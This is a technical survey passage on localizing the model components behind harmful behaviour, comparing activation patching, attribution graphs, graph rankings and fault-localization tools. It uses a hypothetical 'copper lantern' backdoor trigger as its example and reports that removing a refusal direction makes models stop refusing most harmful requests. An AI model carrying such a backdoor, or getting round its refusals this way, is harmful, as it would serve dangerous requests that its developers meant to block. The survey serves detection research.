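Wulff and Cangelosi took 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations and altered the instructions by using synonyms, using more general words, reversing directions such as "left", naming an object that wasn't there, or deleting the instruction. They then patched the layers in the part of each model that generates movements and measured the error of the predicted movement against the demonstration.

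The attribution estimates closely followed the exact effects in GR00T N1.7 (correlation 0.946) but not in π0.5 (0.089). With reversed directions, attribution patching predicted effects near zero or slightly positive in four of π0.5's layers, while exact patching gave strongly negative ones. Excluding these cases raised the correlation only to 0.097, so they explain only part of the disagreement.

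The two models differ in several ways, so the study can't show which difference makes the gradient unreliable. A developer would have to compare the two methods on a sample of components in the model under investigation, because good agreement in other models doesn't guarantee good agreement in that one.

### Exact patching depends on the prompts and the metric

Exact patching has no approximation error, but its results apply only to the chosen pair of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "The Colosseum is in", where patching with a prompt about the Louvre finds components that handle the landmark, and patching with an Italian version finds components that handle the language. Patching does not detect components that respond equally to both prompts, even if the answer depends on them.

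In the backdoor example, comparing "copper lantern" with "copper kettle" can find the neuron that detects the trigger. If both prompts contain the trigger but only one asks for something dangerous, that neuron is active in both and gets a score of zero, and the comparison would instead find components that detect dangerous requests.

The choice of metric can also distort the ranking. A component that raises the answer's logit by 2 may raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer the logit difference, but it can improve even when a patch restores nothing, because a patch that damages the model may make it less sure of the wrong answer. Looking at the logits of the correct and wrong answers separately reveals this.

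The remedy is to use several prompt pairs and metrics. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also recommends testing new prompts and patching unrelated components as a control. If patching unrelated components restores the behaviour just as well, the original result is weak evidence of where the behaviour originates.

### Activations the model never produces

A patched run combines one component's output from the reference prompt with other outputs from the harmful prompt. Each value may be normal on its own, but the combination may never occur in ordinary use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that several common interventions push activations outside their natural distribution. The patched model might then give the expected answer through a route it doesn't normally use.

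Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, deliberately built such routes. They added 24 hidden units at a time to four language models. The units were inactive on every test prompt and became active only when an intervention pushed the network beyond its normal range. They could then switch the units off to tell whether a successful intervention had depended on them. They ran about 1.4 million interventions, some copying whole activations and others changing only a single direction.

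One existing safeguard measures how far the patched activation lies from normal ones. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures did worse than chance at detecting successes that relied on the hidden units. They scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where 1 is perfect detection and 0.5 is chance. The interventions that relied on the hidden units tended to be closer to normal activations than the others.

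Liu and Chen's own test restricts each neuron after the patch to the range of values seen in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the patch's effect disappears. The score was between 0.82 and 1.00 when individual neurons left their normal range. It fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models when every neuron stayed in range and only the combination of values was unusual.

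The problem seems rare in GPT-2 and Pythia without the added units, where at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one grammar task. But these interventions used a direction found by training, and Liu and Chen had excluded the directions that normally carry the information. Ordinary patches between well-matched prompts are probably safer. They are also better than setting an output to zero, which usually takes the model further from its normal range.

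### Later components that compensate

Later components can compensate for a removed component (self-repair) and hide much of its effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a typical compensation of 70%, so a component that contributes 1 point would appear to contribute only 0.3.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) measured where the compensation comes from. After ten attention heads were removed from GPT-2 XL, the rest of the network restored 0.97 points of the answer's lead. Of this, 0.51 points came from components that took over some of the removed heads' work, and another part came from heads that normally suppress the answer but did so less after the removal.

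*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the opposing components are already active in the undamaged model, so compensation need not mean that a backup has switched on. Suppose one head adds 3 points and a later head responds by subtracting 1. Removing the first head also removes this response, so the total falls by only 2. The ablation would then underestimate the first head's own contribution, even though nothing has replaced that head.

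Researchers can look for backup components by removing the main ones, then testing which others have become more important. They can also patch a suspected group together or add components to the reference run, as in the example with two heads. These steps are unnecessary if researchers only want to know how much the behaviour changes when one component is missing, because compensation by the backups is then part of the correct answer.

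### Blaming the source of a conflict

Patching can also point to an early component when the failure lies in a later one. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, describe this problem with an arithmetic task. The model has to infer from examples such as "8 ? 6 = 14" and "3 ? 5 = 8" that the question mark means addition, then apply the rule to a new pair of numbers. If one example follows a different rule, such as subtraction, the model often uses that rule even though most of the examples contradict it.

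Jiao and colleagues divide the process into two phases. Early and middle heads encode both rules, which creates a conflict that late heads must resolve. If a researcher patches an early head with its output from a prompt without the wrong example, the conflict never reaches the late heads, and the model answers correctly. Patching then locates the fault in the early head, even though that head only encoded what was in the prompt and the late heads failed to follow the majority.

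Jiao and colleagues argue this point without testing it. To find the late heads responsible, they measured how much each head directly raised the correct rule's score relative to the wrong rule's while the conflict was still present. They then disabled the heads whose contribution to that relative score had fallen most. This improved performance by up to 10% in the smallest model and by about 1% to 4% in the other three, while disabling random heads made it worse.

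But disabling the early heads that were most sensitive to the wrong example also helped, by up to 11%. The experiment therefore can't show which group is at fault, because that depends on whether the developer expects the model to ignore a wrong example from the start or to detect it and override it later.

Direct contributions are also an uncertain substitute for patching. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compared the two in two reward models, which score answers when language models are trained. The average rank correlation was −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other, so the components that contributed most to the score were not the ones whose replacement changed it most. A head that ranks high on direct contribution still needs an intervention to confirm its role.

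### Patching several components together

Patching attention heads one at a time cannot reveal a pair that mask each other's effects. In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that the joint effect of several components in GPT-2 could be larger or smaller than the sum of their separate effects, so they search for the set of components with the largest joint effect.

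Trying every set is impossible. GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads, but there are about 770 trillion ways to choose ten of them. Yan and colleagues make the search manageable by allowing partial patches. Each component $i$ gets a setting $m_i$ between 0 and 1, and its output becomes

$$\bar h_i = (1-m_i)\, f_i(\bar g_i) + m_i\, h'_i$$

where $f_i(\bar g_i)$ is the output that the component computes from its current input, and $h'_i$ is the stored output from the other run. At $m_i = 0$ the component works normally, and at $m_i = 1$ the patch is complete.

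The algorithm then adjusts all the settings together by gradient descent. It minimizes

$$\frac{1}{1+\ell(m)} + \lambda_1 \sum_i m_i + \lambda_2 \sum_i m_i(1-m_i)$$

where $\ell(m)$ is the joint effect on the metric. The term with $\lambda_1$ penalizes large sets, and the term with $\lambda_2$ penalizes partial patches. Both penalties start small and grow, so the search can explore many combinations before it has to commit itself. It keeps the components with settings above 0.5 and stops when the set is small enough.

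In one test, Yan and colleagues looked for the attention heads behind gender bias in GPT-2 medium. They used pairs of prompts such as "The technician told the customer that she" and the same sentence with "he", and measured how far a patch shifted the model's preference between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical continuations. They compared their algorithm with two simpler methods. One picks the heads with the largest individual effects. The other, greedy selection, repeatedly adds the head that most increases the joint effect.

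| Method | Effect with 10% of heads | Effect with 40% of heads | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest individual effects | 0.191 | 0.205 | 2.8 minutes |
| Greedy selection | 0.208 | 0.237 | 357 minutes |
| Yan and colleagues' algorithm | 0.203 | 0.233 | 1.6 minutes |

The new algorithm nearly matched greedy selection in less than a hundredth of the time. In this model, it did modestly better than choosing the heads with the largest individual effects. In one test on Llama-3.2-1B, it did worse when selecting 10% of the heads, with a joint effect of 0.366 against 0.450 for the individually strongest heads. At 40% of the heads, the joint effect of the individually strongest heads fell to 0.366, while the new algorithm reached 2.449. Adding heads that are strong on their own can therefore weaken the combined effect.

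Gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the best set, and the choice of components affects the result. When Yan and colleagues put attention heads and single neurons in one pool, the algorithm selected almost only neurons, which are far more numerous and have a stronger combined effect. Treating each layer's neurons as one component gave a more balanced selection. In LLaMA-13B, a set of ten selected this way contained eight attention heads and two MLP blocks. The method identifies components that matter together, but a researcher would still need path patching to find which of them pass signals to the others.

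## Applying a service-style ranking to a transformer

Activation patching has to rerun the model for every component it tests. A ranking like the ones operators use on microservices would need only an anomaly score for each component and a graph of how the components connect. No published study appears to have tried such a ranking on harmful behaviour in a language model, but a network small enough to calculate by hand shows how it could go wrong.

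### A network with three components

Suppose a trigger phrase raises the output of component $a$ from 0 to 1. Two later components read this output, with $b = 10a$ and $c = 2a$, and the score of the harmful answer is

$$3c + 0.1b$$

Without the trigger, everything is zero. With it, $b$ is 10, $c$ is 2 and the harmful score is 7. Restoring $a$ to its normal value removes all 7 points, because $b$ and $c$ then also return to zero. Restoring $c$ removes 6 points, and restoring $b$ removes only 1. Component $b$ is a bystander, meaning it changes a lot when the behaviour occurs but has little effect on it.

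To rank these components like services, take the size of each change as the anomaly score. Changes spread from earlier components to later ones, so the walker moves from $b$ and $c$ back to $a$. Component $a$ gets a self-loop because no other component comes before it. At a restart rate of $\alpha$, the walker's shares of time are

$$r_a = 1 - \tfrac{12}{13}\alpha, \qquad r_b = \tfrac{10}{13}\alpha, \qquad r_c = \tfrac{2}{13}\alpha$$

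Component $a$ ranks first while $\alpha$ is below about 0.59, and the bystander ranks first above that. Component $c$ ranks below $b$ at every restart rate, although it has six times $b$'s effect on the answer. The walker can reach $b$ and $c$ only by restarting, so their order follows their anomaly scores. Squaring the scores, as Khan and Farea do in large graphs with a few very high scores, would increase $b$'s lead over $c$ from a factor of 5 to a factor of 25.

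The problem arises partly because the three outputs have different scales. Suppose that $b$ and $c$ also respond to other inputs, and that in ordinary text the outputs of $a$, $b$ and $c$ have standard deviations of 0.1, 5 and 0.5. Dividing each output's change by its standard deviation gives scores of 10, 2 and 4. The order is now $a$, $c$, $b$, as in patching, and it stays the same at every restart rate.

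However, the agreement depends on the spreads. If $b$'s spread is 0.5 instead of 5, its score rises to 20 and it outranks $c$ again, although its effect on the answer is still 1 point. (A spread this small requires other inputs that usually offset $a$'s effect on $b$. But any spread below 2.5 puts $b$ ahead of $c$, including the spread of 1 that $b$ would have if $a$ were its only input.)

| | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
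|---|---|---|---|
| Points removed by restoring the normal value | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Raw change | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| Walk on raw changes, restart rate 0.15 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Walk on raw changes, restart rate 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.11 |
| Change divided by spread | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| The same, with $b$'s spread at 0.5 | 10 | 20 | 4 |

None of these scores accounts for how strongly the answer depends on each component. The answer changes by 3 per unit of $c$ and 0.1 per unit of $b$, and multiplying these rates by the raw changes gives the correct effects of 6 and 1. Attribution patching does this multiplication, and its estimates are exact in a linear network like this one.

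Pham described a similar problem in services, where a caller can amplify a small slowdown in its backend. However, a slow caller usually makes the customer wait, whereas a component of a neural network can change greatly without affecting the answer.

### Checking the assumptions

Call graphs are sparse, as a random walk requires, but GPT-2 small is densely connected. Each of its 156 attention heads and MLP blocks can pass information to every component in later layers, and a head can also pass information to the MLP block in its own layer. That makes 11,298 possible connections, or about 72 per component, even with one node per component for all token positions.

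Many of these connections may hardly matter for a given prompt. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) found that a small part of the network, mostly in the early layers, was enough to reproduce the top of a model's ranking of possible next tokens. So a sparse graph may exist for each prompt. But finding it requires measuring which connections matter, and a ranking that takes little compute was supposed to make such measurements unnecessary.

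A dense graph also makes the walker drift towards the input. If it starts in the last of GPT-3's 96 layers and each move takes it to one of the earlier layers with equal probability, it reaches the first layer after about five moves on average. At a restart rate of 0.15, it averages 5.7 moves between restarts, so it will often end up in the first layer whatever caused the harmful answer. Raising the restart rate reduces the drift, but in the toy network it ranks the bystander first.

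Here too, the walk cannot represent opposing effects. Suppose $b$ lowers the harmful score by 0.5 per unit instead of raising it by 0.1. Then $c$ adds 6 points, $b$ subtracts 5, and the harmful score is 1. Restoring $b$ would make the answer more harmful, but the walk treats $b$ as before because $b$'s anomaly score is still 10.

Such opposition occurs in real models. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) studied what happens in Llama-2 when an instruction forbids a particular word. Of the 35 components in the circuit, 28 were attention heads, and the most important heads suppressed the forbidden word. If a harmful answer appears because heads like these have stopped working, a developer needs to know that they normally suppress it, but a walk on unsigned changes loses this information.

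Two further operations change how a disturbance spreads. The first is the softmax in the attention heads. When a head attends to two tokens, raising one token's score by 4 can increase its share of the attention from 50% to 98%, but raising it by another 4 adds less than 2 percentage points. An edge with a fixed weight would give both increases the same effect.

The second is normalization, which rescales the residual stream before a component reads it. Suppose the stream has only two entries, 9 and 12, and normalization divides them by the vector's length, 15. A component that uses only the first entry reads 0.6. If another component raises the second entry to 40, the length becomes 41 and the first component reads 0.22, although the first entry is still 9. Services that share a processor affect each other in a similar way.

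In many models, the magnitude of the residual stream also grows exponentially from layer to layer, as *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) points out. Later components may therefore have to write larger values to have the same effect, so a ranking by raw change will tend to place them too high.

A transformer's architecture determines its graph, so there is no need to learn the graph from data. *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (2026), for example, uses the model's computation itself to map how faults can spread.

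This advantage also weakens the case for a random walk. Operators infer causes from observations partly because they can't reset the payment service's latency to yesterday's value during an outage to see how the checkout page responds. Researchers can make this kind of change to a component of a neural network and measure the effect. A random walk would therefore be worth using only if it saved a lot of computing time or found components that patching misses.

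### Layers that change most and layers that matter most

In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) compared the size of the internal changes caused by misspelled prompts with the effects of those changes in five language models with between 3.8 and 9 billion parameters. They added six kinds of noise to school mathematics problems, including typos, errors like those from scanned documents, random capital letters and words that sound alike.

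For each layer, they measured two things:

- The shift is one minus the cosine similarity between the average residual stream on the clean problem and on the noisy one. It is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction.
- The recovery is the share of failed problems that the model solves after the researchers replace that layer's output with its value from the clean run.

They also replaced the outputs of all layers at once. This should make the model answer as it did on the clean problem, so a low recovery means the patching itself is unreliable. Only Phi-3.5 and Llama-3-8B met the 80% requirement, with recoveries of 100% and 90%.

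In these two models, the layers that shifted most tended to be those where restoring the clean output helped least, with rank correlations between shift and recovery of −0.72 to −0.88. In Llama-3-8B, patching worked best in layer 1 and remained useful up to layer 8, while the shift kept growing towards the output. Someone who ranked the layers by shift would therefore have started near the output, far from the layers where patching helped most.

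Part of this pattern may come from the patch itself. Patching a clean output into layer 1 gives nearly the whole network clean input, while patching one into a late layer leaves noisy versions of the problem in the earlier layers, where the model can still use them as it generates its solution. Recovery would then fall with depth even if all layers were equally involved in the failure.

This could explain the result for Llama-3-8B, but it fits Phi-3.5 less well, because Phi-3.5's shift is largest near the input. In Gemma-2-9B, which has a similar pattern of shifts, the correlation was positive (0.39). Labiosa and colleagues suspect that unreliable patching distorted this figure, since replacing all of Gemma's layers restored only 60% of the answers.

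The evidence is also weaker than the strong correlations suggest. Neighbouring layers give similar values, so the team estimates that each correlation is based on the equivalent of only three to five independent observations. The patching tests used 50 problems for Phi-3.5 and 100 for Llama-3-8B.

The size of the shift was also a poor predictor of which model would fail more often. With three new kinds of typing error, the last layer shifted about five times as much in Llama-3-8B as in Phi-3.5. Yet Llama-3-8B still solved 87% to 90% of the problems it had solved without noise, while Phi-3.5 solved 60% to 72%.

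The gap between early and late layers may widen in bigger models. In the Qwen2.5 family, the shift in the last third of the layers was 1.6 times the shift in the first third at 1.5 billion parameters, and 4.1 times at 14 billion. A ranking by shift would then favour late layers even more.

Labiosa and colleagues also tried to repair the models. They trained small sets of extra weights, called adapters, in different groups of layers and measured the change in the share of noisy problems solved. In the three models with usable results, adapters in the deepest group worked best, but they raised accuracy by only 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points. Adapters in each model's worst group lowered accuracy by 5.3 points in Phi-3.5, 6.4 in Llama-3-8B and 7.8 in Qwen2.5-7B.

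Their explanation is that an adapter in an early layer disturbs all the layers after it, including on clean problems. They conclude that the layers with the highest recovery are the worst places for an adapter. The figures for Phi-3.5 don't quite support this. Patching worked best in layers 1 to 8, but adapters in the first ten layers lowered the score by only about 1 point, and adapters in later layers lowered it more.

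Individual attention heads show a similar mismatch. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced 30% of the tokens in ordinary text with random ones and examined the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. The heads whose attention spread out more tended to be induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. The heads whose clean output best restored the model's predictions tended to be copying heads, which raise the score of the tokens they attend to.

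Copying and recovery had a rank correlation of 0.74, which fell only slightly after the team accounted for each head's layer and the size of its weights. Copying had a correlation of only 0.13 with the change in attention, so a developer who looked for unusual attention patterns would have had little chance of finding the heads that mattered most for recovery.

A change in a model's internal state can even be unrelated to whether the model fails. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) compared typo-containing questions that models answered correctly with those they answered incorrectly. The typos shifted the internal state in the same direction in both groups, and this direction differed from the one that separated right and wrong answers to clean questions.

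These studies concern noisy text, not harmful behaviour, and noise disturbs the whole input. A backdoor trigger may disturb a much smaller part of the network, but it also has effects unrelated to the harmful answer. For example, the words "copper lantern" activate whatever the model associates with metals and lamps, and this activity would all count as abnormal compared with a prompt without the phrase.

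### Tracing influence back from the answer

A ranking can avoid this problem by working backwards from the answer to what contributed to it. Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic use this kind of calculation to simplify attribution graphs, which map the steps a model takes to produce one token.

To build these graphs, they first train a substitute for the model's MLP blocks. It consists of features, units that are mostly inactive and often correspond to a recognizable concept. The nodes of the graph are the active features, the input tokens, the possible output tokens, and error nodes, which account for what the substitute fails to reproduce. They fix the attention patterns and normalization divisors at their values from the original run so that the direct effects between nodes are linear.

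The weight $A_{s \to t}$ of the edge from node $s$ to node $t$ is the activation of $s$ multiplied by the strength of its connection to $t$. Short prompts can produce graphs with millions of edges, so the researchers keep only the nodes with the most influence on the output:

1. Take the absolute value of every edge weight.
2. For each node, divide the weights of its incoming edges by their total, so that they add up to one.
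3. Add up the influence along all paths to the output, multiplying the weights along each path.

If $P_{ts}$ is the share of $t$'s input that comes from $s$, and $p_t$ is the probability of $t$ if it is an output token and zero otherwise, the influence of $s$ is

$$I_s = \sum_t P_{ts}\,(p_t + I_t)$$

This is a random walk backwards from the answer, without restarts. The walker moves to each source with a probability equal to that source's share of the input, and $I_s$ is the average number of visits to $s$. The walk always ends because the graph has no loops.

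In the toy network, $c$ supplies 6 of the 7 points and the bystander $b$ supplies 1, so their influences are 6/7 and 1/7. Because both receive all their input from $a$, its influence is 1. These values have the same ratios as the patching effects, which are 6 for $c$, 1 for $b$ and 7 for $a$. The calculation does not use anomaly scores or ordinary spreads, so $b$'s large output does not raise its rank.

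The method also did well on real features. For 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off every feature in turn and measured how much the output changed. Influence predicted this change best, followed by the weight of the feature's direct edge to the output, and then the size of its activation. One feature's influence on another also agreed fairly well with the effect of switching off the first (rank correlation 0.72).

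But using absolute values causes the same problem with opposing effects as a walk on unsigned changes. In the version of the toy network where $b$ subtracts 5 points, restoring $a$ removes only 1 point, while restoring $c$ removes 6. The influence calculation still ranks $a$ first, with a score of 1 compared with 6/11 for $c$.

The ranking also favours the input. In the toy network, the trigger phrase supplies everything that $a$ receives, so its influence is also 1. In a full graph, every path traced backwards ends at an input token or an error node. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), which traces mistakes with a related technique, describes a mathematics problem where almost all the relevance went to the marker that opens every text and hardly any went to the reasoning in the prompt.

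The marker can rank so high because this kind of tracing doesn't compare the run with a normal reference run. It measures how much each component contributed to the answer, and a component that is active on every prompt may contribute a great deal. To locate a backdoor, a developer would have to compare the graphs for prompts with and without the trigger.

A more serious gap for backdoors is that the graph holds attention patterns fixed, so it doesn't show why a head attended to a particular token. When a model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the graph gives the word "National" almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects which tokens the heads attend to.

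In the hypothetical "copper lantern" backdoor, one attention head carries the trigger signal only if the request is dangerous. If another component detects the danger and controls where this head attends, the graph would not attribute that effect to the component. Patching the component would reveal the effect, because patching lets the attention patterns change.

Anthropic's largest substitute for an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original in only half of the test cases. Error nodes correct its output on the prompt under study, but they have no incoming edges, so a trace that reaches one can't go further. Services without traces create similar dead ends in a call graph. Anthropic estimates that training a substitute for a model with 9 billion parameters takes about 3,800 hours on an H100, a graphics processor for AI work, but researchers can then reuse it for any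 number of prompts.

### Rankings based on attention

Other graph rankings use attention weights, which the model computes anyway. They rank the tokens in the input, so they could at most show which words a harmful answer depends on.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced attention rollout, which follows attention backwards through the layers. For each layer, it averages the attention weights $W$ of all heads and mixes them with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for the information that the residual stream carries forward unchanged:

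$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$$

Multiplying these matrices across layers estimates how much each input token contributed to each final position. Abnar and Zuidema tested this on a six-layer model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn and compared the effect on the prediction with the word's attention score. For the last layer, the rank correlation was 0.71 for rollout and 0.29 for raw attention weights. In DistilBERT, a larger pretrained model, they compared the scores with gradients instead, and the correlations were only 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention.

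Their models could read text in both directions, but they warn that rollout will favour the first tokens in models that write from left to right. Suppose a text has two tokens. The first can attend only to itself, and the second gives 80% of its attention to the first in every layer. After one layer, rollout assigns 40% of the second position's content to the first token. After twelve layers it assigns 99.8%, even though the model may not have used the first token for anything important.

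*Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* (Erel, Dünkel et al., 2025) introduces TokenRank, a method developed for image models that is closer to PageRank. It treats a single attention matrix as the transition probabilities of a walker that moves from token to token, and ranks the tokens by how often the walker visits them in the long run. A token therefore ranks high if it receives attention from other tokens that themselves receive a lot. Where necessary, the method adds random restarts to make the ranking unique.

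Erel and colleagues removed the highest-ranked image patches step by step and measured how quickly the models' classification accuracy fell. The table shows the average accuracy over all steps as a share of the original accuracy, so a lower figure means that a method was better at finding the important patches.

| Patches removed in order of | ViT | CLIP | DINOv1 | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
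| Total attention received | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| TokenRank | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.64 |

TokenRank did best in all four model families, but most of the improvement over random choice came from simply adding up the attention each patch receives. Following indirect paths helped most in DINOv2.

Without restarts, TokenRank's random walk would move to the first token and stay there in a model that writes from left to right. *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) applies personalized PageRank to attention in language models to decide which tokens to keep in memory, not to explain a failure.

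Heavy attention can also mislead within a single model. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) examined a transformer trained on a number-theory task, in which many input positions correspond to prime numbers. The positions for 11 and 13 received the most attention. When the researchers patched each position, 31 had the largest effect although it received almost no attention in the head they examined, and 11 was not among the top ten.

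### Graph rankings of failures

Only a few studies have used graph rankings to explain a model's decisions or mistakes, and none of them ranks layers, heads or MLP blocks as possible sources of harmful behaviour.

*Explanations of Black-Box Models Based on Directional Feature Interactions* (Masoomi, Hill and colleagues, 2023) presents the algorithm most like a service ranking. The algorithm runs personalized PageRank on a graph of input features, such as the words of a film review. Its random walk restarts more often at words with large Shapley values, which measure the average effect on the decision of adding a word to different combinations of the other words. An edge leads from one word to another if the second still matters when the first is present.

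In "The movie is the worst; surprisingly awful", the Shapley values suggest that "surprisingly" has a strong influence. The graph has no edge from "worst" to "surprisingly", because "surprisingly" no longer matters once the model has read "worst". The ranking can therefore correct a misleading individual score. But the graph's edges come from experiments that remove words, so they measure effects on the model's decision, unlike the edges of a call graph.

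Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, applied PageRank to failures inside a language model. They studied models that answer questions from retrieved documents and sometimes answer incorrectly even when the documents contain the correct answer. For each of three question sets, they built attribution graphs with tokens as nodes for 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers by Llama-3 8B.

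The highest PageRank score in the graph tended to be larger for incorrect answers, meaning that information flow was more concentrated on a single token. Guo and colleagues combined this score with other properties of the graph, such as the length of its longest path, to detect errors. The shape of the graph therefore contains information about failures, but this doesn't show that the highest-scoring token caused them, since information may simply collect there. The method doesn't try to identify a faulty component.

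*Risk and Refusal* (2026) used the influence calculation to select features in graphs of how Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B respond to messages about suicide, keeping the nodes that carried 90% of the influence. The study also tested a direction in the residual stream that makes the models refuse. With this direction removed, they refused 12% and 2% of harmful requests, compared with 94% and 89% with a random direction removed. This confirms that the refusal direction matters, but it doesn't test the feature ranking, because the experiment didn't remove the features with the most influence.

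## Fault-localization tools built for neural networks

Software engineers have also built tools that search a neural network for its faulty part. Most of these tools look for poorly trained neurons, programming mistakes or damaged memory, not for harmful behaviour. Several use a method from ordinary debugging that compares failed runs with passing ones.

### Suspicion scores from passed and failed runs

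In an ordinary program, a developer can run many tests, record which lines each test executes, and look for lines that run mostly in failing tests. Engineers call this spectrum-based fault localization. *DeepFault* (Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen, 2019) applies it to neural networks by treating each neuron like a line of code. A neuron counts as active in a run if its output exceeds a chosen threshold.

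For each neuron, let $a_f$ be the number of failed runs in which it is active, $n_f$ the number of failed runs in which it is inactive, and $a_p$ the number of passed runs in which it is active. The Ochiai score, one of three that Eniser and colleagues tried, is

$$\text{Ochiai} = \frac{a_f}{\sqrt{(a_f+n_f)(a_f+a_p)}}$$

A neuron scores 1 if it is active in every failed run and in no other. Suppose a developer has 50 harmful and 50 harmless runs. A neuron that is active in 40 of the harmful runs and 10 of the harmless ones scores $40/\sqrt{50 \times 50} = 0.8$. A neuron that is active in all 100 runs scores $50/\sqrt{50 \times 100} \approx 0.71$, although its activity doesn't distinguish harmful runs from harmless ones.

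Tarantula, another of the three scores, is the share of failed runs in which the neuron is active, divided by the sum of that share and the share of passed runs in which it is active. The table compares the two.

| Active in harmful runs | Active in harmless runs | Ochiai | Tarantula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 25 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
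| 1 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| 10 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Tarantula gives the neuron that is always active a lower score, but it gives the maximum score to a neuron that was active in a single harmful run. The neuron in the last row could be one that normally makes the model refuse. Its inactivity might be the reason for the harmful answers, yet both its scores are low because a neuron must be active to score highly. A developer investigating why a model stopped refusing would also have to count the runs in which a neuron was inactive.

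The scores also can't distinguish a source from the components that pass its signal on. In the "copper lantern" backdoor, the early neuron, the middle head and the late block are all active in every harmful run. If no harmless prompt contains the phrase, all three score 1. If 10 of the 50 harmless prompts contain it, the early neuron, which detects the trigger, falls to an Ochiai score of 0.91 and ranks last, while the other two stay at 1 because they respond only to dangerous requests.

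### DeepFault and suspicious pathways

DeepFault scores every hidden neuron separately for each class of image and selects those with the highest scores. Eniser and colleagues tested it on six small image classifiers. Three recognized handwritten digits from MNIST and had 150 or 160 hidden neurons each. The other three recognized objects from CIFAR-10, such as dogs and cars.

These networks had no planted faults, so the researchers couldn't check the ranking against a known answer. They tested it by slightly altering correctly classified images to raise the activity of the suspicious neurons. In one digit classifier, raising the activity of the neuron with the highest Ochiai score left 16% of the images correctly classified, compared with 59% for randomly chosen neurons. With ten neurons, the figures were 20% and 75%. The random neurons were distributed across the layers in a similar way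 to the suspicious ones, so depth alone doesn't explain the difference.

The third score, D\*, worked on the digits but not on the objects. One object classifier still correctly classified 90% of the images altered with D\*, compared with 79% for random neurons and 16% for Ochiai.

However, this test shows only that the selected neurons can push the network towards a wrong answer. Suppose the network sometimes mistakes a 4 for a 9. Neurons that recognize a 9 will be active in those failures, so they will look suspicious for images of a 4. Raising their activity will produce more such mistakes, even though they may recognize 9s correctly.

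Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee (2023), in *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks*, objected that DeepFault considers each neuron on its own and ignores how errors travel between layers. Their method looks for suspicious pathways:

1. Start with the score of the predicted class and divide it among the neurons in the layer below, in proportion to what each contributed. Repeat this down to the input. The resulting share is the neuron's relevance.
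2. In each layer, keep the smallest group of neurons whose relevance adds up to more than 70% of the class score.
3. Calculate suspicion scores for these neurons from the passed and failed runs.
4. Join the most suspicious neurons of each layer into a pathway.

If $x_j$ is the output of neuron $j$ and $w_{jk}$ the weight of its connection to neuron $k$ in the next layer, its relevance is

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{x_j w_{jk}}{\sum_i x_i w_{ik}}\, R_k$$

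For example, if neuron $k$ has a relevance of 10 and receives 6 units from one neuron and 2 from another, the first gets a relevance of 7.5 and the second 2.5. The influence calculation for attribution graphs is similar, but it uses absolute values, whereas relevance can be negative.

Hashemifar and colleagues tested the pathways by altering images to activate the suspicious neurons layer by layer, while keeping the neurons in earlier layers active. They report a fault detection rate of 96.75%, compared with 89.90% for DeepFault. As in the earlier study, the rate comes from altered images, not from faults whose locations were known.

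The improvement seems to come mainly from a better way of altering the images rather than from the pathways. When the researchers used the same kind of pathway but activated all its neurons in one step, the best rate was 60.61%, well below DeepFault's.

Hashemifar and colleagues also take the similar results of different suspicion scores as support for their approach, but part of this agreement is unavoidable. One score they added, Barinel, equals $a_f/(a_f+a_p)$. On the same set of runs, Barinel and Tarantula both depend only on the ratio of $a_p$ to $a_f$, so they always rank the neurons identically. DeepFault therefore produced identical figures with the two scores on all six networks.

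### Earlier tools for training bugs

*DeepLocalize* (Wardat, Le and Rajan, 2021) looks for mistakes in the code that builds and trains a network. It records each layer's outputs, weights and gradients during training. It stops when it finds an invalid number, weights that no longer change or a loss that starts to rise, and it reports the layer and the stage of the calculation where this happened.

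Wardat and colleagues collected 40 faulty models from Stack Overflow and GitHub to test DeepLocalize. It detected 34 of the faults and located 21. The best built-in check in Keras, the library the models used, detected 32 but located none.

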